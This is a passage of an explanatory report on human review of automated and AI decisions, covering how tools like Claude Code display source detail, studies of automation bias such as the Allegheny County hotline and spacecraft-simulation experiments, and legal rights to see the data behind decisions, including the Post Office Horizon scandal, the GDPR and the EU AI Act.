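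From 17 February, the default display also showed the current file or search term beneath the summary line while the agent was working, according to Anthropic's release notes. This helps someone watching at the time more than someone who comes back an hour later. An independent programmer's patch, *Show File in Collapsed Read*, restores the file names to the finished summary line. According to the patch's description, the program already had the names but dropped them from the display when the line collapsed.

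In March, Anthropic also collapsed the lines for requests to outside data services, but let users search the full transcript. A later setting removes decorative borders and animations for screen readers, according to Anthropic's documentation. This makes the output easier to listen to, but doesn't ensure that it includes the file names.

Anthropic had a problem, since nobody can read everything an agent does over several hours, but it was probably wrong to treat all detail alike. A file name takes up a few words and can show that the agent has misunderstood the task, whereas the file's contents may run to thousands of lines that the user has seen before. Cherny said that Anthropic might hide more as models improve, but that it was too early to do so. However, users who can't see what the agent is reading will find it harder to judge when models have improved enough.

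### Designing the screen

The evidence supports showing the source in the same view as the result. If a doctor clicks on "Continue tacrolimus" in an AI-written note, the transcript should open beside it at the point where doctor and patient discussed the drug. The doctor can then compare the two without having to remember one while searching for the other.

The software should highlight the relevant passage and, as with matched quotations, keep the surrounding text visible. Irons and colleagues chose passages by the words they share with the answer. This can work even when the answer is wrong, because a false statement about feeding predators still leads to the paragraph on that subject. It works less well when the answer gets the subject itself wrong.

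Designers should be careful about adding a green tick or the word "verified" to the highlight. Neither experiment tested these labels, but a tick serves as a recommendation, as the explanations did, and gives the reader even less reasoning to dispute.

Suggesting where to look may be a safer kind of help. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes an optional Claude Code feature in which a second AI process occasionally rereads the conversation and points out something the user may have missed, such as a trade-off the agent made without mentioning it. The process can't open files, so it can flag only what is already in the conversation. Users might also assume that nothing is wrong when they see no warning.

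The full record should be one step away from the result, because passages alone are a poor basis for checking a list or a summary. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code's full-screen display can click a collapsed result to see its full output. By default, though, the program deletes saved sessions after 30 days.

For large collections of documents, a useful overview can also show what the system did not use. *VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental office chatbot that draws every document as a dot, groups the dots by topic and highlights the ones it used. Someone asking about a product launch could see that the chatbot had skipped a whole group of files on the subject, which an ordinary list of citations would not show.

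From the overview, users could open AI-written summaries of each group and then the files. In a test with 14 people, the map helped them notice and correct a poor choice of documents. It was less helpful for verifying answers, and the researchers were concerned about trust in the summaries. This is a weakness of putting AI summaries between readers and the source, since readers may stop at the summaries and check one derived result against another.

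Some designers go further and show the evidence before the system's answer. Warren and colleagues describe two versions. In one, called cognitive forcing, a person makes their own judgment before seeing the system's answer. A caseworker in Rotterdam, for example, could have read a recipient's file and recorded an opinion before seeing the risk score. In the other version, the system presents evidence for and against each possible answer and recommends none of them.

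This approach prevents people from simply agreeing with the system's answer, because they have not seen it. But it is slow, since the person does most of the work the system was supposed to save. It also can't help where the system chooses which files people open, as Rotterdam's ranking did. It seems best suited to decisions that are few and serious, or to a random sample of a larger number.

Finally, people who need the detail should be able to switch it on once and leave it on. One extra key press is trivial for a single result, but an agent may open hundreds of files in an afternoon, and few people will press the key every time. Claude Code now has a setting for this, and *UI & Display*, a guide to its options, describes how to start the program in the default, verbose or "focus" view.

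Even when people can change how much of the source they see, most will see the default and may never learn that they can change it. The default should therefore include the details that are short and likely to expose a mistake. A medical note, for example, might show the matching line of the transcript beside every drug and dose, with the rest of the conversation one click away.

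## Whether people catch errors when they can see the data

More people open the evidence when it is placed beside a result, but they can still accept a wrong result after opening it. The best field evidence on whether access helps comes from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault in 2016 and 2017 produced some wrong risk scores while staff could still look up the correct records.

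### A fault at the Allegheny County hotline

When someone calls to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The screener has the caller's account and can look up the family in county records, which hold hundreds of details about earlier child welfare cases, criminal history and other matters. In August 2016 the county added a risk score from 1 to 20. Two models use those records to calculate it. One predicts whether the county will place a child outside the home, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the display also labels the investigation mandatory, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

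The fault made some database queries return zero instead of a number or a "yes". The model could therefore score a family with a long history as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made. The analysis excluded reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

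| What the screener saw | Which cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | All | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Only those labelled by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Those that should have scored higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The rest | About 30% |

Screeners were about twice as likely to investigate a family shown with a middling score if the true score was higher, so they were not simply following the score on the screen. When a case should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score appeared, even if the placement score shown was more than 12 points too low.

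Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only in the highest band, and even there the county investigated more than half of the families labelled mandatory by mistake. Some of those families probably warranted a visit anyway, since the county investigated about 45 percent of all the reports in the study and many of the errors were small. The fault may also have made low scores easier to doubt. A screener who finds three earlier cases in a file has a concrete reason to distrust a score of 4, but rejecting a score of 19 requires deciding that an unremarkable file is complete.

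A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model would have calculated from correct inputs, and even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to a child's safety. But the social workers who visited the families tended to agree with the screeners. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

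### Whether the records made the difference

Every screener could open the records, so the study can't show how well screeners would have caught errors without them. The screeners also had information from the phone call. Families with underestimated scores were at higher risk by the model's own standard, so the people reporting them may have described more serious situations. A screener who heard such a call might have ordered an investigation without opening a file. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that the screeners' information could have come from either the call or the records. They also point out that it would be unethical to run an experiment that gave screeners false scores for real children.

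Screeners who ignored the score would have produced much the same pattern, because they would have based their decisions on the family's circumstances. However, the county's screeners do seem to have used the score. Among cases that met the mandatory threshold, the share investigated rose from 58 percent before the county introduced the tool to 71 percent afterwards.

De-Arteaga and colleagues consider access to the records a key reason for the result, which seems likely because the correct history was in the files. But they also mention that the screeners had time to look and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The tool showed screeners only the score, not its inputs. Showing the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the original records. The experiments by Irons, Warren and their colleagues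 suggest that either could happen.

### Later studies of child welfare scores

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of its own researchers' study of the same hotline, describes a worker who looked through a family's criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant, a judgment that someone with only the score could not have made.

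The study found that workers' decisions had smaller racial disparities than the tool's scores would have produced alone. Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced disparities between Black and White children in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. These results are compatible because Rittenhouse compared screeners with and without the tool, while the earlier study compared screeners using the tool with the tool by itself. Screeners using the tool seem to have produced smaller disparities than either the screeners or the tool would have alone.

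Screeners managed this without much help in understanding the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites another group of researchers, who found that the screeners had received very little information about how it worked. The screeners considered it unreliable because it sometimes behaved unexpectedly, and they made a game of working out together what affected the score. Their distrust may have helped, since it gave them a reason to keep reading the files.

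*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial elsewhere in the United States, in which teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which families to investigate. The trial randomly split 4,681 cases into two groups, and the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for only one of them. A model calculated the score from child welfare records the teams could already see. Children in the group with the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of cases in both groups.

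The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score led them to talk more about factors it left out, such as who lived in the home and what had changed recently. Grimon and Mills think the score may have saved the teams from having to search for a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. Both groups had the records, so the trial measures the benefit of the score, not of access to the records. It does show that people can still use other information when they are given a score.

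### A wrong diagnosis in the laboratory

Students in a laboratory did much worse at catching errors than the Allegheny screeners, even though they could see clearer evidence. Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to find faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The next day, 14 of them worked alone and 42 had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault. The researchers told the second group that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check every diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then gave one wrong diagnosis.

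Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without it diagnosed the same fault correctly. The readings therefore contained enough information to identify the fault.

Until that point the aid had been useful. Students who had it ordered the right repair almost every time, while those working alone did so about 91 percent of the time. By a rough calculation, people with such an aid will outperform people working alone as long as it is wrong less than about one time in five. This assumes that people with the aid are always right when it is right, and that 57 percent of them (24 of 42) are right when it is wrong. It also assumes that they would check no more carefully if the aid failed more often, and that all mistakes are equally serious. In practice, a rare mistake that nobody catches may do far more harm than several small ones.

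The experiment's main strength is how precisely it measured checking. The software hid each tank level, flow rate and graph until the participant clicked on it, then displayed it for ten seconds and logged the click. The researchers had worked out which readings were needed to confirm or rule out each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, others required three or four, and the hardest required two readings and two test adjustments to the system. A participant's score was the share of these steps they completed before ordering a repair.

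By this measure the students checked well, completing an average of 93.5 percent of the necessary steps while the aid was working. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which was a sensible way to save time. They were less thorough when checking was harder, completing 97.6 percent of the steps for the simplest faults and 91.1 percent for the hardest. The students whose aid also carried out the repair were the most likely to skip the test adjustments.

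Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to catch the error, and the other seven had skipped a necessary step. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, evidently because they noticed something odd. Those who missed it spent no more time than when the aid was right.

Many organisations could make the same mistake if they judged human review by whether staff opened the file, a test the 11 students would have passed. Time spent on the page is a somewhat better sign, but only checking reviews against known errors shows whether people are catching them.

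### Looking but not seeing

Manzey and colleagues suspected that some of these students had "looked but not seen", meaning that they opened the right reading without taking in what it showed. The students might instead have understood the reading and trusted the aid anyway. The researchers couldn't tell which from clicks alone, so they ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the participant had opened and what those readings showed.

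This time only 11 people accepted the wrong diagnosis:

| What they had done | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Skipped at least one necessary reading | 6 |
| Opened every reading but could not correctly report what they had seen | 4 |
| Opened every reading, reported them correctly and still followed the aid | 1 |

Three of the four who could not report the readings correctly said that the nitrogen flow had been normal. It was much lower than normal, but it would have been normal if the aid's diagnosis had been right. They seem to have remembered what the diagnosis led them to expect. The one person who knew that the readings contradicted the aid could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

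Four people are not many, and some of them may have forgotten the readings or misreported them to justify their choice. But only four of the 77 people who caught the error could not recall all the readings they had checked. Poor training is also an unlikely explanation, because everyone had to pass a 45-minute practical test before taking part, according to *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey.

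In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, the philosophers Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish "weak" automation bias, in which people follow a system without consulting the contrary evidence, from "strong" automation bias, in which they know about that evidence and follow the system anyway. They compare the weak kind to negligence and think the strong kind involves surrendering one's judgment to the machine. The four students' errors don't fit neatly into either category. The students had consulted the evidence, so they weren't negligent in the ordinary sense, but they weren't knowingly deferring to the aid either.

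Easier access might have helped the six people who skipped a reading. The other five had already opened everything, so they would have needed something that made them work out what the readings meant. For example, the screen could have required them to enter the nitrogen flow, or what it should be if the diagnosis was correct, before they could order a repair. Manzey and colleagues did not test this.

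### Having seen the system fail

Having already seen the aid make the same kind of mistake protected students most in these experiments. In the second experiment, half of the students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Students who worked through the longer session after an early failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent for those without that experience. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking just as thoroughly.

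This kind of learning seems quite specific. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 2008) used the same simulation and warned 24 students that the aid might fail. During training, half of them also saw it fail to raise an alarm for two faults. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80 percent of those who had only been warned failed to notice in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The two groups did about equally well at noticing a second missed fault.

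When the aid then raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, having seen missed alarms made no difference. As mentioned earlier, about three-quarters of the participants followed the aid. Those who did were split almost equally between the groups, and a fifth of them had checked everything they needed to. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the reverse result, in which people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for missed alarms.

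A hospital that wants doctors to check AI-written notes should probably show them examples of several kinds of error. A doctor who has seen one note list a blood test that was never done may start checking the tests but still overlook a symptom that another note leaves out.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The results of the second experiment are more encouraging, but they are consistent with the review if "prevented" means eliminated, because two people still followed the aid after seeing it fail. The session also lasted only a few hours, so it can't show whether one bad experience keeps people alert for a year.

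### Showing less aggregated data

Two experiments found little benefit in showing people more detail at the outset to get them to check. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly psychology students, used a dashboard to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. Half of them saw a single percentage score for each applicant on the first screen, while the others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Everyone could click through to more detail about each applicant's background, and from there to a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

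The researchers had planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and it underrated a third because it did not recognise the Austrian degree title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the detailed pages.

The group with separate ratings spent longer on the first screen than the group with a single score (181 seconds against 106 in the first task). But they did not look at more of the detailed pages, and they chose no better. In the first task they selected 4.28 of the five best applicants on average, compared with 4.17 for the single-score group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the paper's abstract, Kupfer and colleagues recommend less aggregated data, but their results do not support this. The three separate ratings are still derived results, so they may just have given people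 more to read before they reached the evidence.

Some participants in the experiment also read a warning that similar systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. In the first task, they opened about 15 of the detailed pages, compared with 8 for people without the warning, and in the second they opened more of the chatbot transcripts. They did not choose better applicants, but they rated their own decisions more highly. Telling people that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it afterwards had no clear effect on checking or accuracy.

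People who opened more of the detailed pages did tend to choose better applicants, but this may only mean that careful people both read more and choose better. The task was also fairly easy. Every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for any method to help. A recruiter with 200 applicants might benefit more from the warning, or might not have time to follow it.

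A master's thesis, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), comes closer to testing access itself. In it, 163 students decided whether to close a school, which they were supposed to do if at least six inches of snow fell. They saw an automated forecast that was right either 70 or 90 percent of the time. Each student made some decisions with only the forecast and others with raw data on four weather variables as well. When the forecast was wrong, the raw data indicated how much snow actually fell, so a student who read it correctly could catch the error.

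Students trusted the forecasts more when they had the raw data, but they followed them less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. If accuracy stayed the same, the additional overrides must have corrected about as many errors as they introduced. Even so, 84 percent preferred having the raw data. An organisation that asked its staff whether access was useful would therefore get a very favourable answer, whether or not it helped them catch errors.

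### Practice, time and authority

The Allegheny screeners did better than Short's students, probably in part because they had more practice reading the source data. The screeners had read case files for a living before they received any scores. The students took part for course credit, and few of them are likely to have had much experience turning weather measurements into inches of snow.

Staff who learn the job after a scoring tool is introduced may use the scores differently from those who learned it before. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examined decisions at a child abuse hotline and found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. The senior workers were also far more likely to order an investigation at the same score. The newcomers' behavior fits the worry that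 they never learn to judge a file for themselves, but it may also be right to follow a good score closely. The comparison doesn't establish which group is right more often.

Time affects how much of the evidence people can use. The students in the life-support experiments also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to an icon that appeared about twice a minute. Their attention was divided, as it would be in a real control room, and this may have made them more likely to look at the data without taking it in. Removing the distractions would probably not solve the problem, though. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found automation bias in medical tasks even when people had only one task to do. They also argue that an error does not count as automation bias if the employer gave the person an unreasonable workload, because the person had no fair chance to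 check. More training for the reviewer would be the wrong remedy in that case.

The Allegheny screeners also had the authority to overrule the mandatory label with a supervisor's approval, and they did so often enough that a third of the cases with that label went uninvestigated. Allegheny County DHS (2024), the department that runs the hotline, says its screeners always have discretion over how to use the score.

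Grimon and Mills simulated how two stricter rules would have performed in their trial. Under one, the algorithm decided alone. Under the other, workers had to investigate every family above a certain score. Workers who were free to disagree with the score probably did better than they would have under either rule. This is weaker evidence than the trial itself, because no real family was subject to either rule.

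### How far the results apply to current AI

The life-support experiments used a simple aid and students, but the research that Jovchevski and colleagues review suggests that experts using modern systems make similar errors. In a 2023 study, wrong recommendations from an AI system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. In a much older flight simulator study, 75 percent of pilots followed an automated checklist that told them to shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent who made that mistake with a traditional checklist. Another study found that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems the automation had not flagged.

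Current AI may be harder to check than the laboratory aid. The students needed only two to four readings for most faults, and those readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. Someone checking an AI-written summary has to read a long document and decide whether a vague phrase or a missing qualification matters. Since trained students can overlook a nitrogen flow that is plainly too low, a tired caseworker can easily overlook a softened sentence on page 30. But professionals know the subject and have more at stake than paid volunteers, which may partly explain why the Allegheny screeners did so well.

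Better AI makes errors rarer, but it also gives people fewer chances to learn what the errors look like. In the second life-support experiment, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the wrong one than students who had seen five. That is mildly reassuring, but the groups were small, and a doctor might see thousands of correct notes from an AI scribe before it makes a dangerous mistake.

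The evidence on loss of skill is weaker than the evidence on automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues treat skill loss as a well-recognised long-term effect, but their paper is about people deferring to machines, and they did not measure skill. Manzey and colleagues measured it over a single day by taking the aid away at the end. The students diagnosed faults as well as before, and faster. But those whose aid had also carried out the repairs got slightly worse at stabilising the system by hand, while the others improved. This supports Bainbridge's argument that people lose the skills a machine takes over, but it also suggests that they can keep their diagnostic skill if they continue to check the evidence themselves.

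A study lasting a few hours can't show how years of daily AI use affect people, especially those who have never done the work without it. The Allegheny study covers the tool's first 17 months, when experienced staff were still new to it. As those people leave, the county will depend more on screeners who have always worked with a score. It could use cognitive forcing to train new staff, having them decide some cases before seeing the score so that they get the practice their predecessors had.

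## Legal rights to see the data behind a decision

The call screeners in Allegheny County could check the records behind a score because their employer gave them access. People affected by a decision usually have to rely on the law for access, and the law has often given them too little information to dispute a wrong figure.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Around 1999 and 2000, the UK's Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as self-employed agents, entered sales and the software kept the accounts. Many soon had shortfalls they could not explain. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*, they could trace the cause of a shortfall under the old paper system but not with Horizon. The Post Office held them liable anyway, and courts convicted more than 900 people of offences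 such as theft and false accounting in cases based on Horizon data.

Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, traced most of one discrepancy to duplicated entries but still had about £1,000 he couldn't account for. He told Computer Weekly that he kept asking the Post Office what to do and got no answer. He also asked for access to the system so he could check the data. Meanwhile, he carried the difference forward because he thought resetting it to zero would mean accepting Horizon's figures.

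Fujitsu kept detailed data on branch transactions in an audit store. The Post Office could request extracts, but its contract limited how many it could have without paying extra. Subpostmasters had only the reports that Horizon produced in the branch. In a 2019 High Court case, whose judgment the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) has published, experts for both sides agreed that subpostmasters would find it difficult or impossible to identify some causes of shortfalls from those reports.

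The Post Office could have looked at the audit data on a subpostmaster's behalf, but it often didn't. An earlier judgment in the same litigation, *Post Office Group Litigation* in the Inquiry's files, concerns a subpostmaster named Stubbs. She said that the Post Office had promised her MP "a full investigation" but that she never saw the outcome of one. According to the evidence at that trial, the investigation consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". A report by the investigator Ron Warmington, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Post Office investigators saw subpostmasters as enemies and that's what they became*, found that the Post Office's investigators focused on getting people to admit to false accounting and showed little interest in what had caused a shortfall.

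Even the audit data might not have settled every case. *The Post Office litigation*, by the law firm Travers Smith, points to poor controls on remote access to the system and a failure to keep proper logs, which raised doubts about who had entered what.

The public inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025. That volume covers the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, and a later one will cover the technology and the prosecutions. Lee Castleton, whom the Post Office successfully sued over a shortfall in 2007, returned to the High Court in January 2026 with a claim against the Post Office and Fujitsu, according to Post Office Scandal's *Claimant's Skeleton Argument* (2026). The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, was also reviewing about 30 prosecutions based on Capture, an earlier Post Office system, according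 to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*.

### The presumption that computers work

English evidence law made the lack of access more damaging. Criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The presumption replaced section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which required proof that the computer was working properly, according to Computer Weekly. A subpostmaster who wanted to rebut the presumption needed evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

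The ministry asked for views on reform in January 2025. Sarah Sackman, then a justice minister, said that a "no questions asked" approach to digital evidence could devastate people's lives. The government also warned that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device works correctly could slow down cases, since a fraud prosecution may involve thousands of digital documents. In September 2026 the ministry still listed the consultation as closed with no outcome, so the presumption appears to remain in place.

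The worry about delay is reasonable if every text message and till receipt needs an expert, but a narrower rule might avoid most of that delay. Prosecutors could keep the presumption for routine evidence but lose it if the defendant disputes a system and they fail to disclose its audit data and known faults. In a case like Horizon, where the computer's figure may be the only sign that any money is missing, the defendant would at least have data to examine.

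### Houston's teachers

Teachers in Houston, Texas, had a similar problem with their performance ratings. The school district rated them partly by a "value-added" score, which compared the growth in their students' test results with the statewide average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores. Its software divided each one by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

Teacher Gain Index = value-added score / standard error

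The index determined which of five ratings a teacher got. An index below −2 meant the lowest rating, "well below", and one from −2 up to −1 meant "below". An expert witness for the teachers said there was no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, yet the two scores led to different ratings. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in 2012 it made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract.

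The facts come from the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in a case that the Houston Federation of Teachers and individual teachers brought against the district. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and refused to show it to the teachers or even to the district. The district did not check the scores it received, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert also tried and failed to reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

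A teacher who found a mistake could not count on a correction. The district said that changing one teacher's information would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, and might change all the other teachers' scores. The judge, Stephen Smith, was more troubled by the possible changes to other scores than by the cost. If each score depends on all the others, a teacher can't verify hers without the data behind everyone else's.

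Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court held that this denied them due process. A general description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. Smith concluded that the teachers likewise needed a chance to test the accuracy of their scores themselves, and he refused to dismiss their claim.

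The ruling is narrow. It allowed the claim to go to trial but did not finally decide it, and as a trial court's opinion it does not bind other courts. The constitutional guarantee it applied restricts only public bodies, so a private school teacher could not have used it. Smith used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had used the right data and calculated the score correctly. The teachers lost their claim that the scores were an irrational way to measure good teaching, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". They also lost their vagueness and equal protection claims.

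No one got to see the software either. Smith wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the parties settled in October 2017. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to terminate teachers as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge the scores. This protected their jobs, but teachers still had no way to correct a wrong score.

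### Personal data under the GDPR

In Europe, Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a more direct route by letting anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. If the organisation makes certain automated decisions, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, explained how these rights fit together in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

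The dispute began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the company gave her a score that showed very good credit and told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was inadequate. The enforcement authority then decided the company had done enough, although it had supplied nothing new, and CK went back to court.

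That court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. The expert listed her personal data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that produced the same value. To let her check that these were accurate, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The EU court gave CK a right to an explanation, but not to everything on this list. The company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it had used and how. Giving her a complex formula would not satisfy this duty, because most people could not follow it. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. Ceelie, the Rotterdam welfare recipient, found this out for her own case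 by entering her details one at a time.

CK's right to check whether the data was correct came from a different part of Article 15, the general right of access to personal data. The court added that the credit profile the phone company had used was also data she could obtain. If it differed from the favourable score she had received, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

The general right can extend to original records. In a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF, the same court held that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data. The copy can include extracts from documents or whole documents if the person needs them to exercise their rights effectively. The man in Rotterdam whose mental health struggles had become a variable in his score could cite this ruling to argue that he should see the caseworker's original comment. A patient could ask for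 the transcript of a visit, unless the hospital had already deleted it.

The right to an explanation of the logic is narrower. It applies at least to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may therefore argue that a person made the decision, as Rotterdam did when it stressed that an employee always did the research. The EU court limited this argument in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA by holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

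### Explanations under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person helps make. It applies when an organisation relied on a high-risk AI system for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many that assess people for benefits, credit or jobs. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, but it does not have to hand over the records.

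*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that the explanation should identify the specific personal data the system used and give people enough information to recognise a breach of the law. BEUC also wants organisations to explain decisions without waiting for a request. These are recommendations for future guidelines and not part of Article 86. An opinion article from the research group AlgoSoc questions how much practical effect the right will have, partly because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The right is probably most useful against an organisation that says a person made the final decision, since the GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply in that case.

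Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it's unclear how many people can use it yet. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't take effect until December 2027, so an organisation could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. Many systems in use by then will also be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

### Credit files in the United States

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act, passed in 1970, lets people see and correct the file that others use to judge them. A credit reporting agency must disclose the information in a person's file on request, along with its sources. If a lender turns someone down because of a credit report, the lender must tell them which agency supplied the report, and they can then get a free copy. If the lender used a credit score, the notice must also include the score and the main factors that lowered it.

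If a person's credit report lists an unpaid loan that belongs to someone else with a similar name, the person can dispute the entry. The agency must then investigate without charge, normally within 30 days. It contacts the lender that reported the loan, and must correct or delete any information it finds to be inaccurate or can't verify. This is more useful than an explanation alone because the person can see the entry and the agency has a deadline for checking it.

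The file may show that a bank reported three missed payments, but not the original records, such as the bank's ledger or the borrower's signed application form. If the bank answers a dispute by checking the same mistaken entry in its own database, it may confirm the error. The borrower should send copies of their own statements with the dispute, and may also need to get the bank's records. The disclosure also doesn't include the scoring formula, so a person can correct the inputs but not recalculate the score.

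### What the AI Act requires operators to see

The AI Act also has rules for the companies that build high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. Under Article 12, these systems must automatically log events that help to identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The article does not generally require them to keep the data behind each result. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, it mentions input data only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those systems must log the input that produced a match, the database they checked it against, and who verified the result. A log for a welfare score could therefore satisfy Article 12 without including the caseworker's notes.

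Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The article does not expressly require the system to show the records behind each result. One developer could reasonably conclude that people need those records to interpret a risk score, but another might supply only a manual and a list of the main factors. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard by itself, since trained students who had been told to check every diagnosis still missed errors.

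Companies that build high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* describes the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Other laws may require a longer period, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. Six months would be far too short for a dispute like Robodebt, in which people had to account for work done up to five years earlier.

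None of these rules on logging, oversight and retention applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists individually, such as decisions about benefits, credit and recruitment.
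- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender could therefore keep an old, unchanged scoring system without ever having to meet the logging rules. The exemption gives companies a reason to put systems on the market early and then avoid significant design changes.

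Regulators can get more information than the public can. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documentation created under the Act when they need it for their work. Under the Omnibus, they must request it through the authority that supervises AI products, which must respond without undue delay. The EU's AI Office can also order companies under its supervision to give it access to their AI systems and to retain data it needs for an investigation. This power to stop deletion could matter a great deal, but it covers only certain systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

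### Clinical software that a doctor can check

The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from medical device rules. To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations. It must also meet three other conditions, one of which excludes software that analyses medical images.

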